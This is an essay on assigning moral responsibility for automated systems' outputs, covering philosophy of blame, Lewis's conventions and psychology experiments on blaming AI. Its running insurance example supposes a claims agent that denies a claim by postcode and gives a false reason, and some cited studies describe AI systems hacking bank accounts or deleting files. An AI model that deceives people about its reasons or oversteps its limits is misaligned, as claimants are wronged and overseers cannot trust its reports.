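# Assigning moral responsibility for the outputs of automated systems

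## What it means to hold someone responsible for what a machine does

Moral responsibility is the relation a person must have to an action or its results for others to be right to praise or blame them. Philosophers have argued about it since Aristotle, mostly with people in mind. Companies and public bodies now use software to make many decisions that people used to make, and when one of those decisions harms somebody, it is often unclear whether to hold the software, the people running it or the companies behind it responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes judging someone responsible from holding them responsible. Judging someone responsible means crediting them with certain capacities and seeing what they did as an exercise of those capacities. Holding them responsible means responding to them in the way that judgement makes appropriate,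 most often by blaming them.

Suppose an insurer uses an automated agent, software that reads a claim, checks it against the policy and issues a decision. A claimant asks for 10,000 dollars that the policy clearly covers, and the agent denies the claim. When asked why, it replies that a document is missing from the file. The actual cause was the claimant's postcode, and the agent would have paid if the same papers had come with a different address.

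The developer is the company that built the agent. The deployer is the insurer, which put it to use. The operator is a clerk at the insurer who supervises the agent and can overturn its decisions. The clerk let this one stand because the stated reason looked ordinary. The case also involves the system itself and the claimant, who is 10,000 dollars short and was given a false reason for it.

The case is invented, but its elements have real counterparts. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026), 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* (2025) describes seven agents that work through simple claims while a human makes the final payout decision, which is roughly the clerk's job. The postcode has a counterpart too. Two Black homeowners in Illinois allege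 that the insurer State Farm took longer over their storm claims, and wanted more proof, than it did with identical claims from white neighbours. In Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025), the computer scientist Mark Dredze explains that where people live correlates with race, so an algorithm can infer race without being given it. These remain allegations, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, according to Haska and Younas's case summary, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*.

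### Causing, blaming, answering and paying

The developer built the agent, the insurer switched it on, the agent issued the refusal and the clerk let it through. All of them helped to cause the refusal, but that does not settle who was at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a laboratory scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, breaks a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but she is not to blame for them. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, the chain of causes would have looked much the same, but she would have been to blame.

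A party can also be a cause without making the final decision. Several American health insurers say that AI never denies a claim. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* (2026), Stacie Sutter, who works for a medical billing company, accepts that this is technically true. But the software selects which cases a human will scrutinize further, and so which cases risk denial.

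A person is blameworthy if they are a fitting target of blame. On most accounts nobody is blameworthy for a harm they had no part in causing, but a person can be blameworthy without having caused any harm. Suppose a manager at the insurer had tried to make the agent refuse claims from poor districts, but a software error had blocked the instruction and the agent had instead learned the postcode pattern from old claims data. The manager is to blame for trying but did not cause the refusal. The philosopher Christopher Kutz doubts that blame should depend on what each individual caused when many people act together. His example is the bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that each pilot could plausibly say their own bombs made no difference. Kutz would judge the pilots by their shared intention to take part. A developer with hundreds of engineers raises a similar difficulty,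 though engineers who build a claims agent don't usually share an intention to cheat anyone.

Blame is something people feel or do. In *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, Brink and Nelkin place at its core an aversive attitude toward someone, based on the belief that the person is blameworthy. Reproaches and demands for an apology are normal ways to express that attitude, but people also blame silently, and they blame the dead. Because blame rests on a belief, people can blame the wrong person. A claimant who phones the clerk and shouts is blaming the clerk, even if the clerk did nothing wrong. An engineer who knew about the postcode problem and kept quiet may be blameworthy but go unblamed, because the claimant has never heard of them. Blaming a blameworthy person can also be a mistake, for instance because it would be counterproductive or because the person doing the blaming is guilty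 of the same thing. Brink and Nelkin set aside a looser use of the word, in which people blame the weather for a road closure. A claimant who blames "the computer" may be using the word only in this sense.

Answerability is being open to a demand for one's reasons and able to respond to it. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, explains it with a damaged car. I drive into your parked car and tell you so. You would not blame me straight away, but you would expect an explanation and could fairly criticise me for walking off with a shrug. I might offer a justification (I swerved to avoid a child) or an excuse (the steering failed, although I maintain the car properly). In either case, I admit that I did it but avert the blame. If I swerved to avoid a snail, I have answered, but you may blame me anyway. If I say instead that Jones was driving, I deny that I have anything to answer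 for.

The clerk can be answerable for the refusal without being blameworthy for it. Conversely, an engineer who hid the problem and has since died may have been blameworthy but can no longer answer to anyone. The automated agent produced a reason on demand, which looks like answering. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) assumes that only humans can really give reasons. On that view, some person at the insurer or the developer owes the claimant an answer, and the agent's output is at most material for it.

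Duff calls the stage after answerability "liability", meaning exposure to blame or to criminal conviction. In insurance, the word more often means a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, which can exist even if no one is to blame. The insurer owes the 10,000 dollars because the policy covers the loss. In IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* (2026), industry representatives acknowledge that insurers stay legally responsible for claims whether or not they use AI. Conversely, a clerk who saw the supposedly missing document in the file and did not bother to overturn the refusal has done wrong, but owes the claimant nothing under the policy.

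The law can also require someone to answer for a harm simply because it happened. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, prosecutors need only show that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food. The shopkeeper can then avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. Duff points out that everyday morality works the same way, although many people find the legal rule unfair to the innocent. Someone who knocks over a vase owes its owner an explanation even if a running child pushed them into it.

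### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people are blameworthy only if they had adequate control over what they did and knew, or were in a position to know, the relevant facts. A visitor whom a child pushes into a vase lacks control, while one who opens a door and knocks over a vase that someone has just put behind it lacks knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) divides the knowledge condition into awareness of what one is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and, more controversially, the alternatives. The clerk knew they were letting a refusal stand, but did not know that it was wrongful or that an honest claimant would lose 10,000 dollars because of an address.

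However, ignorance is not always an excuse. In the entry's main example, John presses what he thinks is a light switch, starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and breaks her arm. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, his ignorance may be his own fault. Michael Zimmerman and others reply that throwing away the booklet counts against John only if he was aware at the time that this was wrong. Otherwise, we have to look for an earlier act that he knew was wrong, and there may not be one. Their opponents think this excuses far too many people. For example, a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds the infant the wrong food seems blameworthy.

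If nobody at the insurer ever thought to check whether the agent treated postcodes differently, then on Zimmerman's view there may be no one there to blame. The rival view allows that the staff may have done wrong by not thinking of it.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the classic account of why learning systems make both conditions harder to meet. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and the operating manual passes control to the operator. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. A system that learns has no fixed list of behaviours. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could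 not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Some of these systems learn by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are part of how they work.

Knowledge is a problem because a neural network stores what it has learned across the strengths of a great many connections, not as a list of rules that someone could read. Matthias concluded that people can feed such a network test cases and observe its outputs, but cannot inspect what it contains or, worse, see what it lacks. Researchers have since worked on techniques for examining the inside of these systems, as Coeckelbergh notes, so the point is less absolute than it was in 2004. Nor does a system's opacity show that its effects were unforeseeable. In the insurance case, nobody may have been able to read "refuse this postcode" inside the agent, but the insurer could have tested it by submitting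 the same claim twice with different addresses.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also replies to the worry about control. If a driver with epilepsy knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during one, they are responsible for the injury even though they had no control of the car at that moment. The chapter treats this as proof that someone can be responsible for a process without controlling it once it has started. It seems more natural to say that the driver had control earlier, when deciding to drive. Either way, the insurer cannot excuse itself merely by pointing out that the agent acted alone. The chapter concedes that there may be nobody to hold responsible when the harm was unforeseeable, and the dispute over the so-called responsibility gap is mainly about how often that happens.

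The clerk's position is more awkward. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (Baum et al., 2022) argues that a human who bases a decision on a system's recommendation is responsible for that decision only if they have an explanation of the recommendation available. The clerk had an explanation, but it was false and showed no sign of being false.

Many philosophers would say that the two conditions don't apply to the agent at all. They usually distinguish an *excuse* from an *exemption*. Someone with an excuse is a responsible agent who is not at fault in a particular case, as may be true of the clerk. Someone exempt, such as a very young child, is not the kind of being from whom others can reasonably demand better. Coeckelbergh treats AI as exempt on the stated assumption that it lacks freedom and consciousness. The handbook chapter reaches the same conclusion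 by arguing that holding something responsible is pointless unless praise or punishment can affect it physically or mentally, and that current machines can't be affected in this way. This argument leaves open whether future machines could be held responsible.

### Desert and future effects

People who agree on all the facts about control and knowledge can still disagree about what justifies holding anyone responsible. One answer is desert, the idea that wrongdoers should suffer blame or punishment because of what they did, regardless of the consequences. The other is forward-looking and appeals to the good that holding someone responsible will do. Moritz Schlick, an early defender of the second answer, wrote in 1930 that the only issue is whom to punish or reward so that punishment and reward achieve their goal. The two answers can lead to different conclusions in the insurance case. If the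 engineer who hid the problem has retired and no one else will hear of the matter, the engineer still deserves blame, but blaming them may do no good. If a public penalty on the insurer would push every other insurer to test for postcode effects, there is a forward-looking case for it even if nobody at the insurer was at fault. A believer in desert will object that this punishes the innocent, which is the standard complaint against forward-looking views. R. Jay Wallace adds that these views overlook what blame is about, which is a particular person and what that person did. Derk Pereboom rejects desert because he denies that human beings have the kind of free will it requires, but he would keep some of our blaming practices to protect victims, repair relationships and improve wrongdoers.

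The claimant, or a judge or regulator who takes up the complaint, therefore has to decide whom to hold responsible, on what ground, and whether that decision still holds if the facts behind it change. An insurer that believed the story about the missing document might repair its upload form or reprimand the clerk, and the next claimant from the same postcode would get the same refusal. The purpose can also change. If the aim is to get the claimant paid, the insurer is the obvious party to pursue. If the aim is to prevent a repeat, repairing the agent may be enough without punishing anybody, and the developer may be better placed to make the repair. If the claimant mainly wants a true explanation, the right party is whichever one can find out what the agent did.

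## How blame works as a social convention

Most people who have been wronged decide whom to blame, and how, by following a pattern they learned as children. The person they blame usually knows the pattern too. In *Reverse-Engineering Blame* (2019), the philosopher Paulina Sliwa treats blaming as a socially recognised activity with its own norms.

*What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), by the philosopher Miranda Fricker, gives an everyday example. Your neighbours promise to look after your dog for a weekend, but you come home to find that they never walked him. Both households accept that people should keep their promises, so you accuse the neighbours of breaking theirs and probably demand an explanation at the same time. They now have to reply, perhaps with an excuse (one of them was rushed to hospital), a justification (a vet told them to keep him indoors) or only an apology. On Sliwa's account,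 an accusation invites replies like these and makes others inappropriate, so changing the subject would make things worse. If you accept the reply, you go back to being neighbours, perhaps after they buy you a drink. If you don't, you might stop speaking to them, or just never leave the dog with them again.

Sliwa compares wrongdoing with promising and consenting, because all of them change what people owe each other. Someone who wrongs you owes you an explanation and perhaps some amends, and the purpose of blaming them is to communicate that change. People who blame others have obligations too. According to the psychology article *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, blame can harm the critic, the target and the community, so communities set standards of evidence for it and expect people to back up their accusations.

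The refused insurance claim follows the same sequence. The claimant and the insurer both accept that insurers should pay what their policies cover, and the automated agent's refusal breaches that norm. The claimant complains, asks why, and receives the reply about a missing document. If the claimant can show that the document was in the file all along, someone owes them a better answer. But the right target for the complaint is much less obvious than in the dog example. The claimant could pursue the clerk, the insurer or the developer, and the best choice depends partly on which of them is willing to deal with the complaint.

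### A convention about whom to blame

A convention is a regular pattern of behaviour that each person has reason to follow because others follow it, though a different pattern could have served the same purpose. Driving on the right is the usual example. David Lewis published the standard analysis in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people want their choices to fit together and can achieve this in more than one way. In one of his examples, a phone call cuts out, and one person has to call back while the other waits, but it hardly matters who does which.

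The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition in full. It concerns a regularity R in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. R is a convention if these conditions hold every time the situation arises:

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow R.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
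4. If all but one of them follow R, everyone wants the last one to follow it too.
5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with R, that would also satisfy condition 4.

The conditions must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

Suppose that disputes over automated insurance claims arise often. The public chooses whom to blame, and industry chooses who takes precautions and keeps records. Each side can choose either the deployer (the insurer) or the developer. The payoffs below are invented, and the public's payoff comes first in each pair.

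| | Deployer takes precautions and keeps records | Developer takes precautions and keeps records |
|---|---|---|
| **Public blames deployer** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Public blames developer** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

A mismatch is worth nothing because the party facing the complaint has no records to explain the decision, and the party that took precautions gets no credit for them. Matching on the developer is worth more than matching on the deployer, on the assumption that a developer can, with one repair, fix the agent for every insurer that uses it. That assumption may be false in practice, but one match has to be better than the other in this game.

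Suppose everyone has settled on the deployer. If the public alone switches to blaming the developer, its payoff falls from 2 to 0. Industry's payoff falls by the same amount if it alone moves the precautions and records to the developer. Neither side gains by switching alone, so settling on the deployer is a Nash equilibrium. Settling on the developer is one too, since the payoff of a side that switches alone falls from 3 to 0. Both equilibria meet Lewis's fourth condition, because a lone switch hurts both sides, and his fifth, because each is the alternative to the other that the condition requires.

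So a society can be stuck with the worse convention even though everyone would prefer the better one. Lewis describes a similar case in which two people can meet at any of three places. Meeting at the best place is worth 1.5 to each and meeting at the worst is worth 1, but if each expects the other at the worst place, both should go there.

Let p be the probability that the developer has taken the precautions and kept the records. Blaming the developer is then worth 3p on average and blaming the deployer is worth 2(1 − p), so the public does better by switching to the developer only if p is above 0.4. A claimant who puts p at 0.1 compares 0.3 with 1.8 and complains to the insurer. Everyone else does the same, so industry has no reason to change. Industry, in turn, does better by having developers prepare only if the probability that the public will blame them is above 0.4. A society with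 no settled habit could do even worse. If each side picked the developer 40% of the time, independently of the other, they would mismatch in 48% of cases and average only 1.2 each.

Lewis thought that people first arrive at a convention by chance, by agreement or because one option stands out, and that precedent then strengthens it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. The insurer stands out in a similar way because its name is on the policy and the refusal letter, while most claimants have never heard of the developer. That explains why people would start by blaming the insurer, but it isn't evidence that blaming the insurer is the better arrangement. To abandon the convention, both sides would have to expect the change at about the same time.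 A well-publicised law might achieve this, but a single complaint would not.

The game simplifies a good deal by treating industry as a single player, although a developer and an insurer would each usually prefer the other to take the blame. This conflict makes Lewis's third condition harder to meet, and it gives whichever company benefits from the current convention a reason to defend it. Critics have also challenged almost every part of Lewis's definition. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that it leaves out the sense that people *ought* to follow a convention. Lewis answered that conventions tend to become norms because people reproach anyone who disappoints others' expectations. For example, a bystander may tell a claimant who shouts at the clerk to take it up with the company.

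Lewis's definition of convention also covers only part of blame. A society could choose whether complaints go to insurers or developers, much as it could choose which side of the road to drive on. It is much harder to see cheating honest claimants and treating them fairly as equally good options.

### What keeps people blaming

One premise of the game is that the public will blame somebody. According to Fricker, people blame each other because doing so brings their moral understanding closer together. In the basic case, which she calls Communicative Blame, I wrong you and you let me know it. The aim is to make me feel remorse, by which Fricker means a pained recognition of what I have done. She attributes this aim to the type of speech act, not to the speaker's intentions, so you need not have it in mind when you complain.

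Fricker's fullest illustration, in *Minimalist Blame* (2025), is the scene in Jane Austen's *Emma* where Mr Knightley rebukes Emma for a joke at the expense of the talkative Miss Bates. Emma blushes but tries to laugh it off, and supposes that Miss Bates didn't understand. Knightley tells her that Miss Bates understood perfectly well. Emma protests that the good and the ridiculous are mixed in Miss Bates. Knightley grants this, and says he would let the joke pass if Miss Bates were rich, but she is poor and likely to become poorer. By the end Emma can't believe how cruel she has been. The rebuke works partly because Knightley listens to her defence and concedes what is true in it. Fricker allows that the accused can also influence the accuser, who may end up admitting to having made a fuss about nothing.

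Blame can also give people reasons they did not have before, an idea Fricker takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Suppose the neighbours don't think a dog's boredom matters. If you blame them for it, you treat them as if they did, and they may come to care a little because they want your respect. This works only if the wrongdoer values the blamer's good opinion, and a large insurer may not value the opinion of one claimant.

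Fricker extends the account to people who blame at a distance. In one example, two friends hear that French lorry drivers may strike, and one blames the union leaders while the other blames the management. Neither expects to influence anyone in France, but each may change the other's mind. People who argue over whether an insurer or a software company is to blame for a bad refusal may also change each other's minds, and many such arguments could produce a shared habit of blaming one or the other.

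A rival explanation is that blame signals the blamer's commitment to a set of norms. *Moral torch fishing* (Shoemaker and Vargas, 2019) argues that theories which define blame by its content all need awkward repairs to deal with counterexamples, and that the various forms of blame share this signalling function instead.

Piovarchy's *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling* uses a public goods game to explain why such signals are useful. In a version with invented numbers, four insurers each have 10 to spend on testing their agents for postcode effects. Every 10 spent creates public trust worth 20, which all four share equally. If all four test, each ends up with 20. If only one skips the tests, it keeps its 10 and gets 15 in trust, so it ends up with 25 while the others get 15. If all four reason this way and skip, each ends up with 10.

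An insurer does best by skipping testing whatever the others do, so this isn't a coordination problem like the choice between blaming insurers and blaming developers. Piovarchy argues that most people co-operate if they expect enough others to, so they need assurance that others will co-operate and a way to deter those who won't. Blame can provide both. If blame lowers a skipping insurer's payoff by more than 5, say through lost customers, testing becomes the better choice as long as the others test.

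The signal is credible only if sending it is a burden. Anyone can claim to care about fairness, but blaming someone is usually unpleasant, may provoke retaliation and may mean giving up a useful relationship. A customer who leaves a cheap insurer over its treatment of other people's claims gives better evidence of caring than one who complains but renews. Piovarchy adds that what matters is the extra burden on someone who doesn't really care, so blame can be credible even when it benefits the blamer overall. The theory also explains why people resent hypocrites. An insurer that denounces a rival's postcode bias without having tested its own agent signals a commitment it lacks, and if many insurers did the same, people would stop believing such signals.

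Silent blame is difficult for both explanations to account for, since nobody receives the message. Fricker answers that a communication is still a communication when someone withholds it, and she borrows the philosopher Coleen Macnamara's comparison with an unsent email, which is still an email. This seems adequate for a grudge that someone might have voiced, but it is less convincing for blame directed at the dead.

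The two explanations also differ in how much they depend on blaming the right party. Someone who berates an innocent clerk may still show onlookers a real commitment to fair treatment, as the signalling theory requires. On Fricker's account that blame fails, because a clerk who correctly understood what they had done would have no reason to feel remorse. The signalling theory therefore explains why people blame better than it identifies whom they should blame, and Piovarchy calls Shoemaker and Vargas's account mostly descriptive. Piovarchy's *Signalling, sanctioning and sensitising* combines the two kinds of explanation. Blame, on this view, signals that people will uphold norms, deters violations and trains people to care about the norms for their own sake.

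### Responsibility as something people do

If these effects keep the practice going, perhaps being responsible is only a matter of having a place in it. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends a view of this kind in Boston Review. She holds that no metaphysical facts settle whether people are responsible for what they do. In her view, holding people responsible is a practice, and it is appropriate because human beings deliberate and act together.

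The argument starts with a person walking alone down a street, who steps over a branch, finds another way if the road is blocked, and rebukes themselves if they trip through inattention. People acting together need some equivalent, and Korsgaard thinks they stay attentive to what they are doing by holding each other accountable. When the group fails because one member was careless, the others have to settle what happened before they can decide whether to carry on. The account extends to strangers because Korsgaard, following Kant, sees the laws of a state as decisions its members have made together, and moral laws as rules for living together that everyone makes.

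According to Korsgaard, blame becomes intractable when people must go on living together but disagree about what their shared life should look like, and so about which actions are faulty. This would explain why arguments about automated decisions are so hard to settle. Insurers and their customers, for example, have to go on dealing with each other. If they disagree about how far software should decide claims, a complaint about one refusal quickly becomes an argument about whether the insurer should have used the software at all.

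Korsgaard's position is easy to confuse with Lewis's. Lewis holds that a convention always has an alternative that would also have worked, but Korsgaard, as a Kantian, does not think a society could just as well have chosen the opposite moral laws. Someone can therefore think that responsibility exists only as a practice and still think that the practice has a rational basis.

### Were the reasons found by looking for them?

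Philosophers have offered many other reasons for holding people responsible, but some readers suspect that the habit came first and people found the reasons later. Tim Duffy's blog, timfduffy, has an essay on whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be morally responsible. The first commenter argues that people hold each other responsible partly out of convention, and that they found many of their reasons by looking for something to explain the convention. The commenter says that looking for reasons this way nearly always turns up false positives, and so would be surprised if most of the reasons were sound.

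The worry is reasonable. If philosophers examined a hundred arguments about blame and kept only those that supported it, they would have an impressive collection whether or not blame was justified, so the size of the collection would be little evidence for blame. The explanations above are open to the same suspicion, since each was an attempt to find a point or function in a practice that already existed. Jefferson (2026), in *Working out how blame works*, justifies blame by its effects but warns that people who do so will tend to find the effects they are looking for. She proposes stating first which effects would justify blame and only then checking whether it has them. Blame may turn out to lack some of them. Brink and Nelkin, for instance, cite research suggesting that blaming children does little to make them adopt the norm in question.

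However, the worry does not show that any particular argument is unsound. A biased search can still find good reasons, so someone has to examine each one. Some philosophers, including Pereboom, have instead looked for reasons to give up part of the practice.

Duffy accepts most of the comment. He agrees that many of the reasons are probably wrong, but leans towards thinking that moral responsibility is a useful convention with no deeper nature. A convention can survive even when people have a false theory of it. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. The belief is false, but people there still understand each other. Matthieu Queloz goes further and argues that blame would stop working if people justified it by its usefulness rather than by the wrong done.

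But the survival of a practice is little reason to favour it. In the game above, blaming the deployer survives indefinitely and leaves everyone worse off than they could be. Duffy's reply therefore needs at least one sound defence of the practice, presumably that it does some good, and the commenter next asked what that good was. If a defence fails, that can also count against part of the practice. For example, if nobody deserves to suffer for what they did, people have one less reason to treat others harshly, though they can still ask the insurer to explain itself and pay.

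### When everyone accepts the blame

Realists about blameworthiness hold that whether someone is a fitting target of blame doesn't depend on whether people accept the blame. Their simplest evidence is that whole communities get this wrong. Suppose everybody who hears about the refused claim blames the clerk for losing a document. The insurer reprimands the clerk, who assumes the accusation is right and apologises. Everyone now agrees about what happened and considers the matter closed, even though the clerk didn't lose the document.

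Someone who sees blame as a convention can explain that error. The practice has standards of evidence, and the accusation failed to meet them because the document was in the file. The error is harder to explain when everybody has the facts right. Jefferson's example is Miss Watson in *Huckleberry Finn*, who might blame Huck for helping Jim, the man she enslaves, to escape. She doesn't do so in the book, but Huck expects it. Her blame would be mistaken even though Huck did help Jim and blaming him would reinforce a norm that her neighbours share. Fricker has a similar worry about a father who thinks girls should not go to school. If his daughter cares what he thinks of her, his blame may persuade her that she was wrong to want an education.

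Conventions can create real facts, but this does not show that they can make someone blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry uses ownership as an example, since convention plausibly makes a house mine. In Miss Watson's town, convention and law made Jim her property in the same way, but this did not make Huck blameworthy.

Jefferson points out that moral mistakes are a problem for every theory of blame, because people who blame others because they think they deserve it can also have bad norms. Korsgaard could also reply, without appealing to metaphysical facts, that if moral laws are rules everyone makes together, a rule that treated Jim as property was never a moral law, because Jim had no part in making it. A realist can accept that reply and still ask where the requirement to include Jim comes from, since Miss Watson's neighbours did not accept it.

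## Whom people blame when automated systems cause harm

To study how people blame machines, psychologists mostly use vignettes, short invented stories in which something goes wrong. Participants read a story and rate how much blame each party deserves. Researchers vary details, such as whether a person or a program made the decision, and compare the ratings.

Many of the results fit the path model of blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues published in 2014. According to the model, people who notice that an event has broken a norm first ask who caused it, and then whether that party did so intentionally. If so, blame depends on the party's reasons, since a good enough reason can justify the act. If not, blame depends on whether the party was obligated and able to prevent the harm.

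In the insurance case, nobody meant the agent to refuse claims by postcode, so blame depends on obligation and capacity. The insurer had both, while the clerk had the obligation but little chance of catching this refusal. It is less obvious whether people would ask the same questions about the agent itself, or how they would answer them.

### Blaming the machine or the person

Philosophers had mostly assumed that people would find it absurd to blame a robot. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this on 513 people in the United States. In their story, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone fell ill, and each participant read one of the twelve.

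Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company, and they blamed the robot only somewhat less than the other two. Jarvis's knowledge affected their judgments far more than its identity did. They also seemed to mean literally that the robot had knowledge, because they did not switch to "knew" in scare quotes when the researchers offered that option. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are real victims, people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. But this difference in blame was only just statistically significant when the robot knew of the pollution, and not significant when it didn't.

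People outside the United States are also willing to blame machines. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which average ratings of AI systems' responsibility were above the midpoint of the scale.

Experiments on driving have had mixed results on whether people blame humans or machines more. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people judged crashes in which a human and an intelligent car shared the driving and both made mistakes, and they blamed the human more. In Franklin, Awad and Lagnado's *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 people judged either human or machine drivers in six crash stories, and the machines got more blame. These results need not conflict, because a human who shares the driving could have stepped in, which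 on the path model is a reason to blame them.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whichever party broke a norm, and blamed humans and machines to the same degree. Its three studies, with 628 participants in all, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the last study, more blame for one party also meant less for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

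### Who chose the means

The machines in those stories acted on their own. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much the system decided for itself. In their five studies, an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user called Henry Brown. In one version, Brown orders the hacking. In another, he asks only for money and the AI chooses the means, and in a third, the AI chooses the goal as well. Roughly 50 to 80 people from Britain and the United States read each version. They rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not force them to blame another less. The average ratings were as follows.

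| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | not in story |
| AI chooses both goal and means | 49.4 | 73.2 | not in story |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored a warning from its own tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User asks for money, developer did too little testing | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

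Ratings of how much each party caused the losses followed much the same pattern. Blame shifted towards the AI when it chose the means, but letting it choose the goal too made no further difference. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered the hacking and Brown carried it out. Brown was rated about 87 for following the order, compared with 47 for an AI that did the same, apparently because people think a human could have refused.

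When a developer who had done too little testing was added to the story, the blame rating for the user, Brown, fell from 49.7 to 36.4, even though he now also left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. The AI's rating did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story reduces blame for the other humans but not for the machine. The evidence for this is thin, because the fall in the user's rating was only just significant and was not significantly larger than the fall in the AI's. In their last study, they described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans. The user's rating fell further, to 28.2, although this change added no human. The developer's high blame ratings are more convincing, and they suggest that people readily blame the company behind a machine.

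Perceived freedom to act may also explain why people sometimes blame a human more when their teammate is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. In each, a two-member team at a bank makes a mistake over loans, and the story doesn't show which member was at fault. In most versions the mistake is seriously harmful, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants in the first study imagined being on the team and rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 if their teammate was an AI and 40.8 if it was a person. In the other studies the gap was between 9 and 14 points, and it appeared whether people judged themselves or somebody else. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and this statistically accounted for the effect where the researchers tested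 it. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, but the result recurred in all four studies. People may similarly blame the clerk who supervises the claims agent, even if nothing in the file shows that the clerk was at fault.

The exact form of human supervision may matter less than regulators suppose. They often distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each decision, from one "on the loop", who steps in only when necessary. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes an experiment in which 260 people read about a patient who died after a hospital's AI system wrongly gave them low priority. Participants rated a nurse's responsibility about the same whether the nurse was in or on the loop, but very differently when the nurse had no role in the decision. The AI's rating hardly changed. In a second experiment, 520 people blamed the hospital's board and IT staff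 more when the system was badly designed for human control, but the effect was small and the nurse's rating did not change. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, also found that people blamed others more when human drivers and soldiers were less involved in the harm.

### Where the blame goes when the system cannot bear it

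Participants in these studies could blame the system as much as they liked. An American jury can't, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault or pay anyone. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted to know where the blame goes instead. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, trained them in the legal idea of fault and gave each of them two of four stories about generative AI:

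- A scammer clones a voice from a woman's TikTok videos to fake a kidnapping.
- A man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from an AI system.
- An editor gives an unpublished manuscript to a system that later leaks it.
- An AI system deletes business files after the man in charge of them ignored advice to make backups.

In the first phase of the experiment, jurors answered yes-or-no questions based on the path model, then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. In the second phase, the researchers told jurors that the AI could not bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three. In the third phase, they did so once more after learning how the law turns percentages of fault into money.

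The path model predicted the order of blame fairly well. In phase two, the party that ranked higher on a juror's own answers got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. The model was much worse at predicting how much blame each party got. Parties with identical answers got shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, against 27% by chance.

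Of the 190 mock jurors who passed the reading checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They had different ideas of what this meant. One gave the AI 65% for deleting the files and saw no separate fault in the company, while another gave it 35% but said it could only delete what the company's settings allowed. Blaming the AI was only weakly correlated with how far jurors thought the AI systems they use could plan (0.12) or feel (0.11). By contrast, Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a South Korean study in which people who saw an AI as human-like blamed it more and the humans less. The link may have been weak among the mock jurors because they rated the systems they use every day, not the ones in the stories.

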